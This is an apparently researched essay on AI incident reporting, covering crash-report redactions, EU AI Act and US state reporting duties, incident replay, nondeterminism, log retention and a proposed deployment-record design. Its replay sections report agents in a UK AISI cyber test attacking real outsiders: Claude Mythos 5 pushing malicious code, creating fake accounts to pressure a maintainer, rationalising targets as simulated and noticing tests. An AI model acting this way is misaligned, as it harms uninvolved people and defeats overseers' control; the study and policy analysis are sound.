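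Tesla files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, found that Tesla has the software version withheld on virtually all of them. The version is therefore hidden from the public in more than four fifths of driver-assistance reports. Tesla argues that disclosure would harm it financially. Owners can already read the version number on the car's screen, but a list of crashes by version would be new. Tesla did release other details in May 2026, when it lifted the redactions on the narratives of its 17 robotaxi crashes, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported.

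In NHTSA's published data, the same line of text replaces every withheld version, so outsiders can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software. For the cars themselves, NHTSA withholds the last six characters of each vehicle identification number for privacy, but publishes a made-up identifier that shows when two crashes involved the same car. It could do the same for versions. Outsiders would then know, for example, that 40 crashes involved one version and 3 involved another, without learning either version's name.

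### Visible versions that are too coarse

The version a company discloses can still be too vague to use. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) collected 648 reports of crashes involving Waymo's self-driving cars in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. After merging different spellings of the same version, Jang found only three versions, and about 99% of the crashes had the same one, "5th Generation ADS Version 10". Waymo probably changed its software during those months without changing this label.

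A finer label would be more useful if companies also reported how far each version had driven. NHTSA doesn't require them to report miles or even the number of cars. Waymo publishes its total mileage voluntarily, but Jang didn't have the mileage for each version. In Jang's model, the crash rate is about 14 times as high under the common label as under one of the rarer labels. This is most likely because the common version drove much more, so the difference is little evidence of which version was safer.

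Companies also interpret the same field differently. In the field for who was responsible for driving, Waymo enters "None" for a car with nobody inside, whereas Cruise, a former competitor, entered "Remote". Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would return 455 Waymo crashes and one crash from all other companies combined. Companies differ even though this field has a fixed list of defined answers, so answers in a free-text version field are likely to vary even more.

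### The EU's draft form for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

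A near miss doesn't count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, counts a condition that puts someone in hospital as serious harm. It treats the AI system as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction, even if a person's actions also contributed, such as those of a doctor who relied on the system's wrong analysis of a scan.

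Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Robin, the pharmacy chatbot, might not count as high-risk. Even if regulators classed it as a medical device, the AI Act report would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the overdose would fall under the medical device rules.

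Suppose Robin were covered all the same. The pharmacy chain would be the provider, because it offers Robin under its own name. It would have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, or 10 if the girl had died. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure and for certain breaches that affect people in several countries. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, might look like this:

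| Field | What the chain could enter |
|---|---|
| System name | Robin |
| Model | Harbor 3 |
| Catalogue or reference number | Blank |
| Serial number | Blank, since there is no physical unit |
| Lot or batch number | Blank |
| Software version | 4.2, the chain's own number for its chatbot code |
| Firmware version | Blank |
| Date of incident | The day of the overdose |
| Estimated number of users affected | 1, or everyone who asked about a dose that week |

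These fields would suit a medical device such as a blood glucose meter. Another field on the form refers to the "manufacturer", so the Commission may have adapted it from a form for physical products.

The entries in the table would be the same whether the overdose came from a faulty checkpoint in a staged rollout, a deleted instruction in the system prompt, a trimmed message or a misrouted request. They would differ only if the chain changed its software version whenever it edited the prompt.

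The chain could explain a deleted instruction in the form's boxes for a description of the incident and its likely root causes. It couldn't explain the rollout or the router, because only the AI company knows about those. The form has no field for a request number, which the AI company would need to find the conversation in its own logs. It also has no field for the time of the incident. It has one for the "date and time" when someone detected the incident, but the format next to it has room only for a year, month and day.

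The lot number is the field the Commission could most easily adapt. If its instructions defined a hosted model's lot as the checkpoint, and AI companies had to give their customers an identifier for it, people filing reports would have something to enter. Otherwise the field will probably be empty even more often than the batch number in drug reports. The Commission doesn't appear to have issued a final form or guidance yet, so it could still make this change.

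### The template for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets a different duty for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template for these reports to November 4, 2025. The template's fields follow Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

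Under Commitment 9, a company reports when the incident happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and the chain of events. It later adds a root cause analysis, which should cover the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. This report is closer to what an investigator needs than the high-risk form, and it comes from the company that has the weights. But the commitment doesn't define how precisely the company must identify the model. In Robin's case, the company could truthfully answer "Harbor 3", which covers both the old checkpoint and the new one. It would include the system prompt and rollout share only if it thought they belonged in the chain of events or the root cause.

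If both duties applied to the overdose, the chain would report its half of the configuration to a national authority, and the AI company would report the other half to the AI Office. The high-risk form has a space for naming any other authority that has received a report, but no field for that report's number. NHTSA handles this better: when two companies report the same crash, it encourages each to include the other's report number in the narrative, and it assigns the incident an identifier so people can match the reports.

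### Logging and monitoring duties

Article 12 of the AI Act also governs the records behind a report, requiring high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system and recognize when it may have become dangerous or changed substantially. The Act doesn't specify what each entry should contain for most systems, but it does for those that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. These must log, among other things, when each use started and ended and who checked the result, but they don't have to log the version.

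The provider must keep the logs for at least six months, but only if they are under its control. The pharmacy chain would have to keep Robin's logs, which wouldn't show that the AI company had changed the checkpoint. Six months may also be too short. If a family found a harmful conversation in the seventh month, the provider might already have lawfully deleted the log.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after it goes on sale. These data could supply the exposure figures missing from the crash reports, because a provider that monitors performance properly will usually know how much people use its system. But the article doesn't require separate figures for each version. The provider must also keep technical documentation that describes the system's version and the changes made over its lifetime. A regulator could use this documentation to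 fill in some of what the incident form leaves out, provided the version number changes when the prompt or settings do.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The postponement covers Article 12. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter but apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they presumably start on the same dates. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

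### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four events that qualify:

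- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A child's overdose or a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify. But a developer would have to report a deceptive model before anyone had been hurt, which the EU's definition doesn't require.

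SB 53 requires the state's incident report form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't require the model's name or version, which is odd given the four events. If thieves had altered a model's weights, the state would need to know whether the altered copy or the one the developer had released caused the harm. It would also want to know whether customers were using a checkpoint that had deceived its developer.

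The public can't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but its information will be anonymized and combined, so it is unlikely to be detailed enough to compare versions.

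New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as defined in California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires a plain description of the event but not the model version. An earlier draft would have tied reporting to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

### Reports filed in 2026

Jang counted 2,450 separate self-driving car crashes in federal data from car companies' reports through August 2026. About two thirds happened in 2025 or 2026.

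Far less is known about reports on chatbots and other general-purpose models. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article from a training company, says that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report under the AI Act by early September 2026, but doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI did have to report an event that summer in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. Herbosch warns that similar future incidents may not be reportable. If OpenAI's report was about the break-in, as seems likely, lawyers and compliance experts disagree about whether one of the year's best-known AI incidents met the legal definition.

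That break-in also shows a limit of forms that identify a system by name. A company may internally test an unreleased model, which may have no public name. An internal checkpoint identifier would then be the only precise answer.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Regulators can ask for the checkpoint, prompt and settings in such an exchange even if no form mentions them. But they have to ask case by case, and the answers won't be comparable unless they ask every company the same questions.

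### How much to require in the first report

There are good reasons to keep the first report short. A company that has to name a cause within days will often guess. Anthropic took about seven weeks to explain why Claude Code had got worse in 2026, and its executives' first explanation was incomplete. A long form may also discourage people from reporting at all. The AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report to meet the deadline, and the draft form has separate options for initial, follow-up and final reports.

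Identifying the version involved in an incident is much easier than finding the cause. If a company logs its configurations, software can copy the checkpoint, prompt version and settings into a report within seconds, but engineers may need weeks to work out which of them caused the incident. A form could therefore require the configuration immediately and leave the explanation for later.

Leaving such facts to the written description would be risky, because people forget to mention even an airbag deployment, which is far more noticeable than a change in a chatbot's reasoning effort. Jang used a language model to judge from each narrative whether the crash was serious enough for the police, and then checked the cases it rejected against the rest of the form. The companies had recorded an airbag deployment in 112 crashes, but at least 20 of the narratives didn't mention it. They had named a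 police agency in 512, but at least 237 of those narratives didn't mention the police.

The company filing the report may not know the exact version or configuration. The pharmacy chain, for example, can't enter a checkpoint it has never seen, and will write "Harbor 3" or "unknown" if the form requires one. But it could supply the time and the request number, and the regulator could then ask the AI company for the rest. A detailed list of settings would also soon be out of date. A form from 2023 might have included a field for temperature, which customers of GPT-6 Astra can't set. An identifier for the whole configuration would stay useful longer than a field for each setting.

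A short first report also works only if the evidence survives until someone asks for more. By late September 2025, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Investigators can often still examine a car after that long, but the user of a hosted chatbot usually has only text. If the father complained to the chain three weeks after the overdose and the chain took its full 15 days to report, the report would arrive 36 days after the overdose. The AI company might have abandoned its rollout in the first week.

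Article 73 of the AI Act partly addresses this. It requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files can all count as alterations. A cautious company might therefore hesitate to roll back a dangerous checkpoint, although the rule applies only during investigations and the company can notify the authorities quickly. An easy solution for hosted software is to save a copy of the whole configuration before changing it.

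The rule also applies to the wrong company in Robin's case. The chain, as the provider, would have to leave Robin unchanged until it had told the authorities. The AI company could keep updating Harbor 3 during that time, possibly without ever hearing about the overdose, unless its contract with the chain required it to preserve the old checkpoint.

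## Replaying an incident on the same and on other models

The cause of an incident can remain unknown even when the report includes the exact configuration. One way to find the cause is to rerun the scenario, first unchanged and then with one thing altered, and compare the results. The most detailed public example comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

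### What Claude Mythos 5 did

From July 25 to 28, UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. On July 28, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercises.

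In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI had made 122 runs with seven models. The only other model to do anything similar was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

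Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that the model attacked a real person because it thought the person was simulated. The log showed what the model had written, but not whether it would have stopped if it had known the person was real.

### Correcting the mistake and running it again

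In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In a long task, the harness periodically replaces the model's history with a summary to fit the context window. The researchers produced such a summary from the saved transcript, edited it and had the model continue from it.

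The researchers wrote 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine conditions, from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, choosing the clarifications at random. They ran each model 25 times per condition, or 225 times in total. The starting point and the rest of the summary stayed the same. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

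None of these runs accessed the internet. Whenever the model used a tool, a simulator made up a realistic result, based on the original transcript where possible. The researchers counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs, even though about four were enough for most of its answers to describe the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. Mistaken identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, which is a large drop but still worrying after such a plain instruction.

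Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. In the runs with 16 clarifications, they asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the tool results in 18 of the 25 runs suggested that the maintainer was real.

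A similar experiment on another incident had a different result. Anthropic had told Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company, and the model attacked a real one with a similar name. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In both incidents a Claude model attacked an outsider during a security exercise, but the replays suggest that a clearer statement of what was authorized might have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack, while Mythos 5 would have needed something closer to a direct order.

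UK AISI could do all this because it had run the original test itself. It knew which model it had used, it had saved the instructions and tool results, and Mythos 5 was still available. It also had the models' full reasoning. When the researchers used summaries of the reasoning instead, 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. They believe these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator with only the summaries might have wrongly attributed the refusals to the agent.

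The replay changed the wording of the original summary, which had called real people "personas". The researchers used neutral wording in every condition, including the one with no clarifications. This made the test of the clarifications fairer, but no condition measures how often Mythos 5 would have continued with the original summary.

### The same scenario on ten models

The researchers gave the same edited summaries to nine other models. In total, the ten models continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 runs. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, never did. Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often did, even in conditions where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. The problem therefore extended beyond one checkpoint and one company.

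This comparison is a little unfair to the other models, because each of them took over an attack that Mythos 5 had planned and begun. A model that would never start such an attack might still continue one that appears in its own history as the main plan. The institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at an exercise, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

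| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 often continued Mythos 5's attack but never got this far with an attack of its own. It may be less restrained than these results suggest, since its stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

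The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built its own replication of another incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of those runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did worst in both organisations' tests, so that ranking is probably reliable. But 1% and 30% are both correct figures for Opus 5, so a report that quotes either one also has to describe the scenario and the starting point.

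Anyone replaying the father's conversation with Robin would have the same two starting points to choose from, and it would be sensible to try both. One is to give the old Harbor 3 checkpoint the whole conversation up to his question about the dose, but this would include the new checkpoint's earlier replies and any mistakes in them. The other is to start from his first message and let the old checkpoint write every reply, but his later messages might then no longer fit.

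### When a model notices the test

If a model suspects that it is being tested, this can bias a replay in either direction. The model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it concludes that its environment is simulated, or behave better if it concludes that someone is testing its values.

The second possibility makes the newer Claude models hard to judge. In the 100 scenarios, the idea of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models recognized the test. Anthropic has some independent evidence, since adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. Still, Opus 5.5's zero would be stronger evidence of safety if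 the model had shown no sign of suspicion.

In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, by contrast, the reasoning contained a correct statement that the tool results were fabricated. The institute therefore left the model out of its main analysis of the replayed incident. The institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated scenarios before its release, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attacks by this model than by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It is unclear how many of these attacks would have happened on the real internet.

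The replay could not use the real internet, because that would have put real people at risk again. A live replay would also have differed from the original incident, since the maintainer had by then seen and refused the code. The simulator was a reasonable substitute but not a neutral one, because Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results and was also one of the models under test.

An ordinary chatbot conversation should be easier to replay convincingly. The father's messages came from a real customer, so a model is unlikely to classify them as staged. The tools are the main difficulty. If the pharmacy has since corrected its leaflets, Robin's search will find the new ones, so an investigator would need the search results from the day of the conversation.

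### Why identical requests get different replies

With most services, an investigator who replays the same request can get different replies even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the software always pick the token with the highest score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

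The number of requests in a server's batch depends on how busy the service is, and the software may split up its additions differently for 3 requests than for 30. This changes the tokens' scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change may switch which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

Horace He's team sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the team rewrote the code so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new code was slower. In a test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

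A provider that wanted to be able to reproduce any past reply would have to accept that slowdown on every request, because it can't know in advance which ones it will need to replay. At temperatures above zero, it would also have to save the random numbers used in sampling. As services run today, replaying an incident gives an estimate of how often a configuration produces a certain kind of reply, but doesn't reproduce the original event.

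A single run can therefore make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it usually is. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so it may have stopped by luck rather than good judgment.

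### How many runs are enough

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all of $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs this to be no more than 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a behaviour that occurs once in 200 runs, $p$ is 0.005 and

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 598$$

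so the tester needs about 600 runs. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the probability. With 25 runs, the number in each condition of the UK replay, the chance of seeing such a behaviour even once is only about 12%.

Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which by the same formula would normally rule out a rate above about 1%. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the institute ran each of 100 scenarios three times, and repeats of one scenario tend to give similar results.

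Comparing two versions takes more runs than finding the behaviour once. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 100 would take about 2,400 runs of each version, by the rule of thumb used for Claude's serving faults. That is practical for a short conversation about syrup, but much less so for an agent that works for hours.

Extra runs don't help if the replay leaves out the condition that triggered the fault. Anthropic couldn't at first reproduce the Claude Code bug of March 2026, partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

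An investigator can still learn a good deal about one person's case from a rate. Suppose the overdose appears in 12% of replays of the father's conversation with the new Harbor 3 checkpoint and in 2% with the old one. Nobody can know what the old checkpoint would have output that day. But if the change of checkpoint only added overdoses and never prevented any, then 10 of every 12 overdoses under the new checkpoint wouldn't have happened under the old one. A civil court could use that, because it only has to decide what is more likely than not. If the rate were 12% with both checkpoints, the investigator should look for the cause in the prompt, the harness or the leaflets.

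### Whether the logs survive

Replaying an incident requires the original input, which many providers delete within weeks. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy was to keep API customers' requests and replies in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Google kept Gemini API requests and replies for 55 days. Anthropic deleted most API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but could keep those it had flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. It could keep chats from its consumer apps for up to five years if the user had agreed to let it train on them.

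If the pharmacy chain's report arrived 36 days after the overdose, an AI company that keeps conversations for 30 days would have deleted this one. If the company kept them for 55 days, an investigator would have 19 days left to ask for it. Abuse filters might not have flagged the conversation, because they mostly look for users trying to do something forbidden, and the father was asking an ordinary question.

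Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't normally store their requests and replies. A pharmacy might well want one, since its customers write about their health. The pharmacy's own log would then be the only copy of the conversation, and if it held only the visible messages, it would lack the leaflets and trimmed history that the model received.

Courts can order companies to keep data, but usually only after somebody has sued. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright cases against OpenAI ordered it to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep saving new data ended that September. Although the order was unrelated to safety, it gave people harmed during those months a better chance of finding the evidence than people harmed before or after.

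Test logs tend to be kept longer because they contain no customer secrets. After the July incident, UK AISI searched about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own. In August 2026, the company found an incident from that January that its first search had missed. With 30-day retention, those transcripts would have been deleted in February.

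### Whether the model survives

Even a perfect log is of limited use if nobody can run the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable because a lawsuit can easily outlast a model's time on sale. However, the promise covers only weights, and Anthropic's quality failures in 2025 and 2026 all came from the software and settings around them, which an investigator would also need. The promise may also leave out checkpoints that the company used only briefly. The January incident involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, not the model that Anthropic later released.

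Preserving a model doesn't give outsiders access to it. Anthropic published the full transcript of the incident with the malicious package so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Anyone can give that transcript to a model they have access to, but Mythos 5 itself is available only by invitation. UK AISI and Anthropic have agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine their incidents. Most people harmed by a chatbot have no such arrangement. A company that builds on an open-weight model can keep its own copy of the weights and run them without anyone's permission.

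When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders may be unable to replay an incident on the version involved, as happened with GPT-4o. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API alias closest to the ChatGPT version. Researchers could still use the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in June 2026, but it predates the sycophantic GG and HH by months. Someone who replayed a conversation from April 2025 on it would be testing an older model with the same name, without ChatGPT's system prompt, memories and safeguards. Lawyers for Alice Carrier's mother could run Alice's messages from June 2025 on the checkpoint that answered them only if OpenAI has kept it and either consents or is ordered to by a court.

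## What a usable deployment record must contain

A saved transcript and a preserved model don't help an investigator who can't tell which configuration to replay. The table shows what changed in the main cases, who knew of the change while it was in effect, and which field in a deployment record would have revealed it.

| Case | What changed | Who knew at the time | Field that would have shown it |
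|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, then the system prompt | OpenAI | Checkpoint and prompt, with exact start times |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Routing, TPU settings and token selection | Anthropic knew of the changes but not the faults | Server group and serving software for each reply |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Default effort, harness and system prompt | Anthropic, though it didn't know that one change had a bug | Effort used, harness version and prompt |
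| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | Whoever made the change | Instructions, author and approver |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | Apparently nobody | The finished instructions, after all the code had run |
| Mistral-7B at Together AI, January 2026 | The whole model behind a name | Together AI and readers of its changelog | Checkpoint that answered |
| Breast screening | Software in the imaging equipment | Probably the equipment's maker | Versions of connected systems |
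| Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable | Transcript and configuration, for replay |

A model version field would have been enough only for the Together AI case and the first half of the GPT-4o case. In most of the other cases, the company had the relevant fact in its own systems but hadn't linked it to the replies it affected.

### Three published proposals

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should include and what companies should keep in case an investigator asks. The report should give the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system and reconstruct them. It should also give the temperature, the random seed, and the name and version of each tool. The company should keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and scaffolding, along with timestamps and identifiers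 for the session and the model. It should also keep the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. After a severe incident, investigators might be allowed to run the same model version in the same environment, on the company's premises or through a special API.

Ezell and colleagues also want a change log for each new model version, covering its training and any changes to the scaffolding or other components. Tying the log to model versions is a weakness, because most of the changes behind Claude's two declines came without a new version. A company that followed this advice literally might not have logged them.

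Sidhu and colleagues' proposed reporting template requires the model's name and version. It also has an optional free-text box called "Deployment configuration", but the instructions mention only the system's level of autonomy and its connections to tools or APIs. The pharmacy chain could write "answers customers directly, searches our leaflets" and leave out the system prompt, the harness version and the reasoning effort. People filing a report can mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, but they can't do this for the version, which they are probably more likely to be guessing.

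Sidhu and colleagues are stricter about what companies should log. Their monitoring guidelines call for a complete, timestamped record of model updates, fine-tuning, changes to safety layers and tool access, and deployment approvals, stored so that unauthorized edits can be detected. But the report template has no field for a request or conversation number, so a regulator with the report couldn't easily find the matching log entries.

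*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for CSET, the Georgetown research group, lists components for a mandatory reporting system. It covers harm in more detail than the other two proposals, including whether the harm is reversible and whether the people affected could have opted out. It would also require reports of near misses. For technical information, companies would submit a system card, a model card and a datasheet about the training data. In April 2025, the GPT-4o card from August 2024 would have met this requirement without giving investigators any information about the update.

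None of the three proposals includes the total use of each configuration or its share of a rollout. Dixon and Frase list "exposed population size", but define it as an estimate of the number of people harmed. Sidhu and colleagues include fields for the numbers of users and non-users affected, which also measure harm. The omission matters because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, explains, an absence of recorded harm may only reflect limited use, incomplete reporting or chance.

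*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tying each approved version to a particular deployment, with its prompts, decoding settings and safety layers. The trail would also show who could change or roll back the system, and whether a disputed output came from a pilot, a partial rollout or a full release. Its aim is "not to preserve every low-level knob", which is a sensible rule for people filling in forms, but Anthropic's worst faults of 2025 were in such low-level settings. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for companies preparing for the AI Act, including who initiated and approved each modification and how the company keeps the system's state from before and after it.

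### A record in three parts

The following design, drawn from these proposals and the cases, has a list of configurations, a table of how much each one was used, and a set of incident reports that link to both. It isn't an existing standard, and companies would need to try it before regulators relied on it.

The list of configurations gets a new entry whenever any layer changes.

| Field | What it contains |
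|---|---|
| Configuration ID | A code for this exact combination |
| Start and end | Times to the second, in universal time, for each group of servers |
| Checkpoint | Fingerprint of the weights |
| Instructions | Fingerprint of everything the company adds to the input, taken after all the code has run |
| Harness, filters and router | Version of each |
| Tools and connected systems | Version of each, with the date of any documents they search |
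| Serving | Hardware, precision, software version, sampling values and default effort |
| Change | What changed, who wrote it, who approved it and which tests they saw |

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight or comma gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A short prompt needs extra protection, because an outsider could guess its wording and check whether the codes match. Adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this. The company must also keep the files themselves, because investigators can't rerun the system from fingerprints alone.

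The list should be append-only, meaning that the company corrects a mistake by adding an entry and never by editing an old one. To make edits detectable, each entry's code can depend on the one before it. If $e_n$ is the text of entry $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, the code for that entry is

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Changing entry 40 would then change its code and the code of every later entry. The company could still secretly recalculate the whole chain, so it should publish the latest code every day. An unchanged code would also show that the company had added no entries since the day before, which readers of xAI's abandoned prompt repository could not know.

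The second part records exposure, which is the number of conversations and replies that each configuration handled each hour, broken down by product and country. It should also record how the company assigned users to configurations, for example at random or by country. The counts have to come from actual traffic, because a rollout plan would not show errors like the one that sent 16% of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

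The company should separately count conversations about topics where errors are dangerous. The pharmacy chain could count questions about doses, which would let it account for differences between its website and its app for parents.

The incident reports are the third part.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Response ID | A random code attached to each reply |
| Time of the reply | In universal time, marked as known, estimated or unknown |
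| Harm | Type, severity, and whether it happened or was a near miss |
| Account of events | In the reporter's own words |
| Configuration ID | Filled in by software from the response ID |
| Attempts to identify it | If the ID is missing, whom the reporter or regulator asked and what they answered |
| Related reports | Numbers of reports to other companies or authorities |

Each reply should have its own identifier, since the prompt or model can change during a long conversation. A "report" button can attach the identifier automatically. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues note that users who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can match to its logs.

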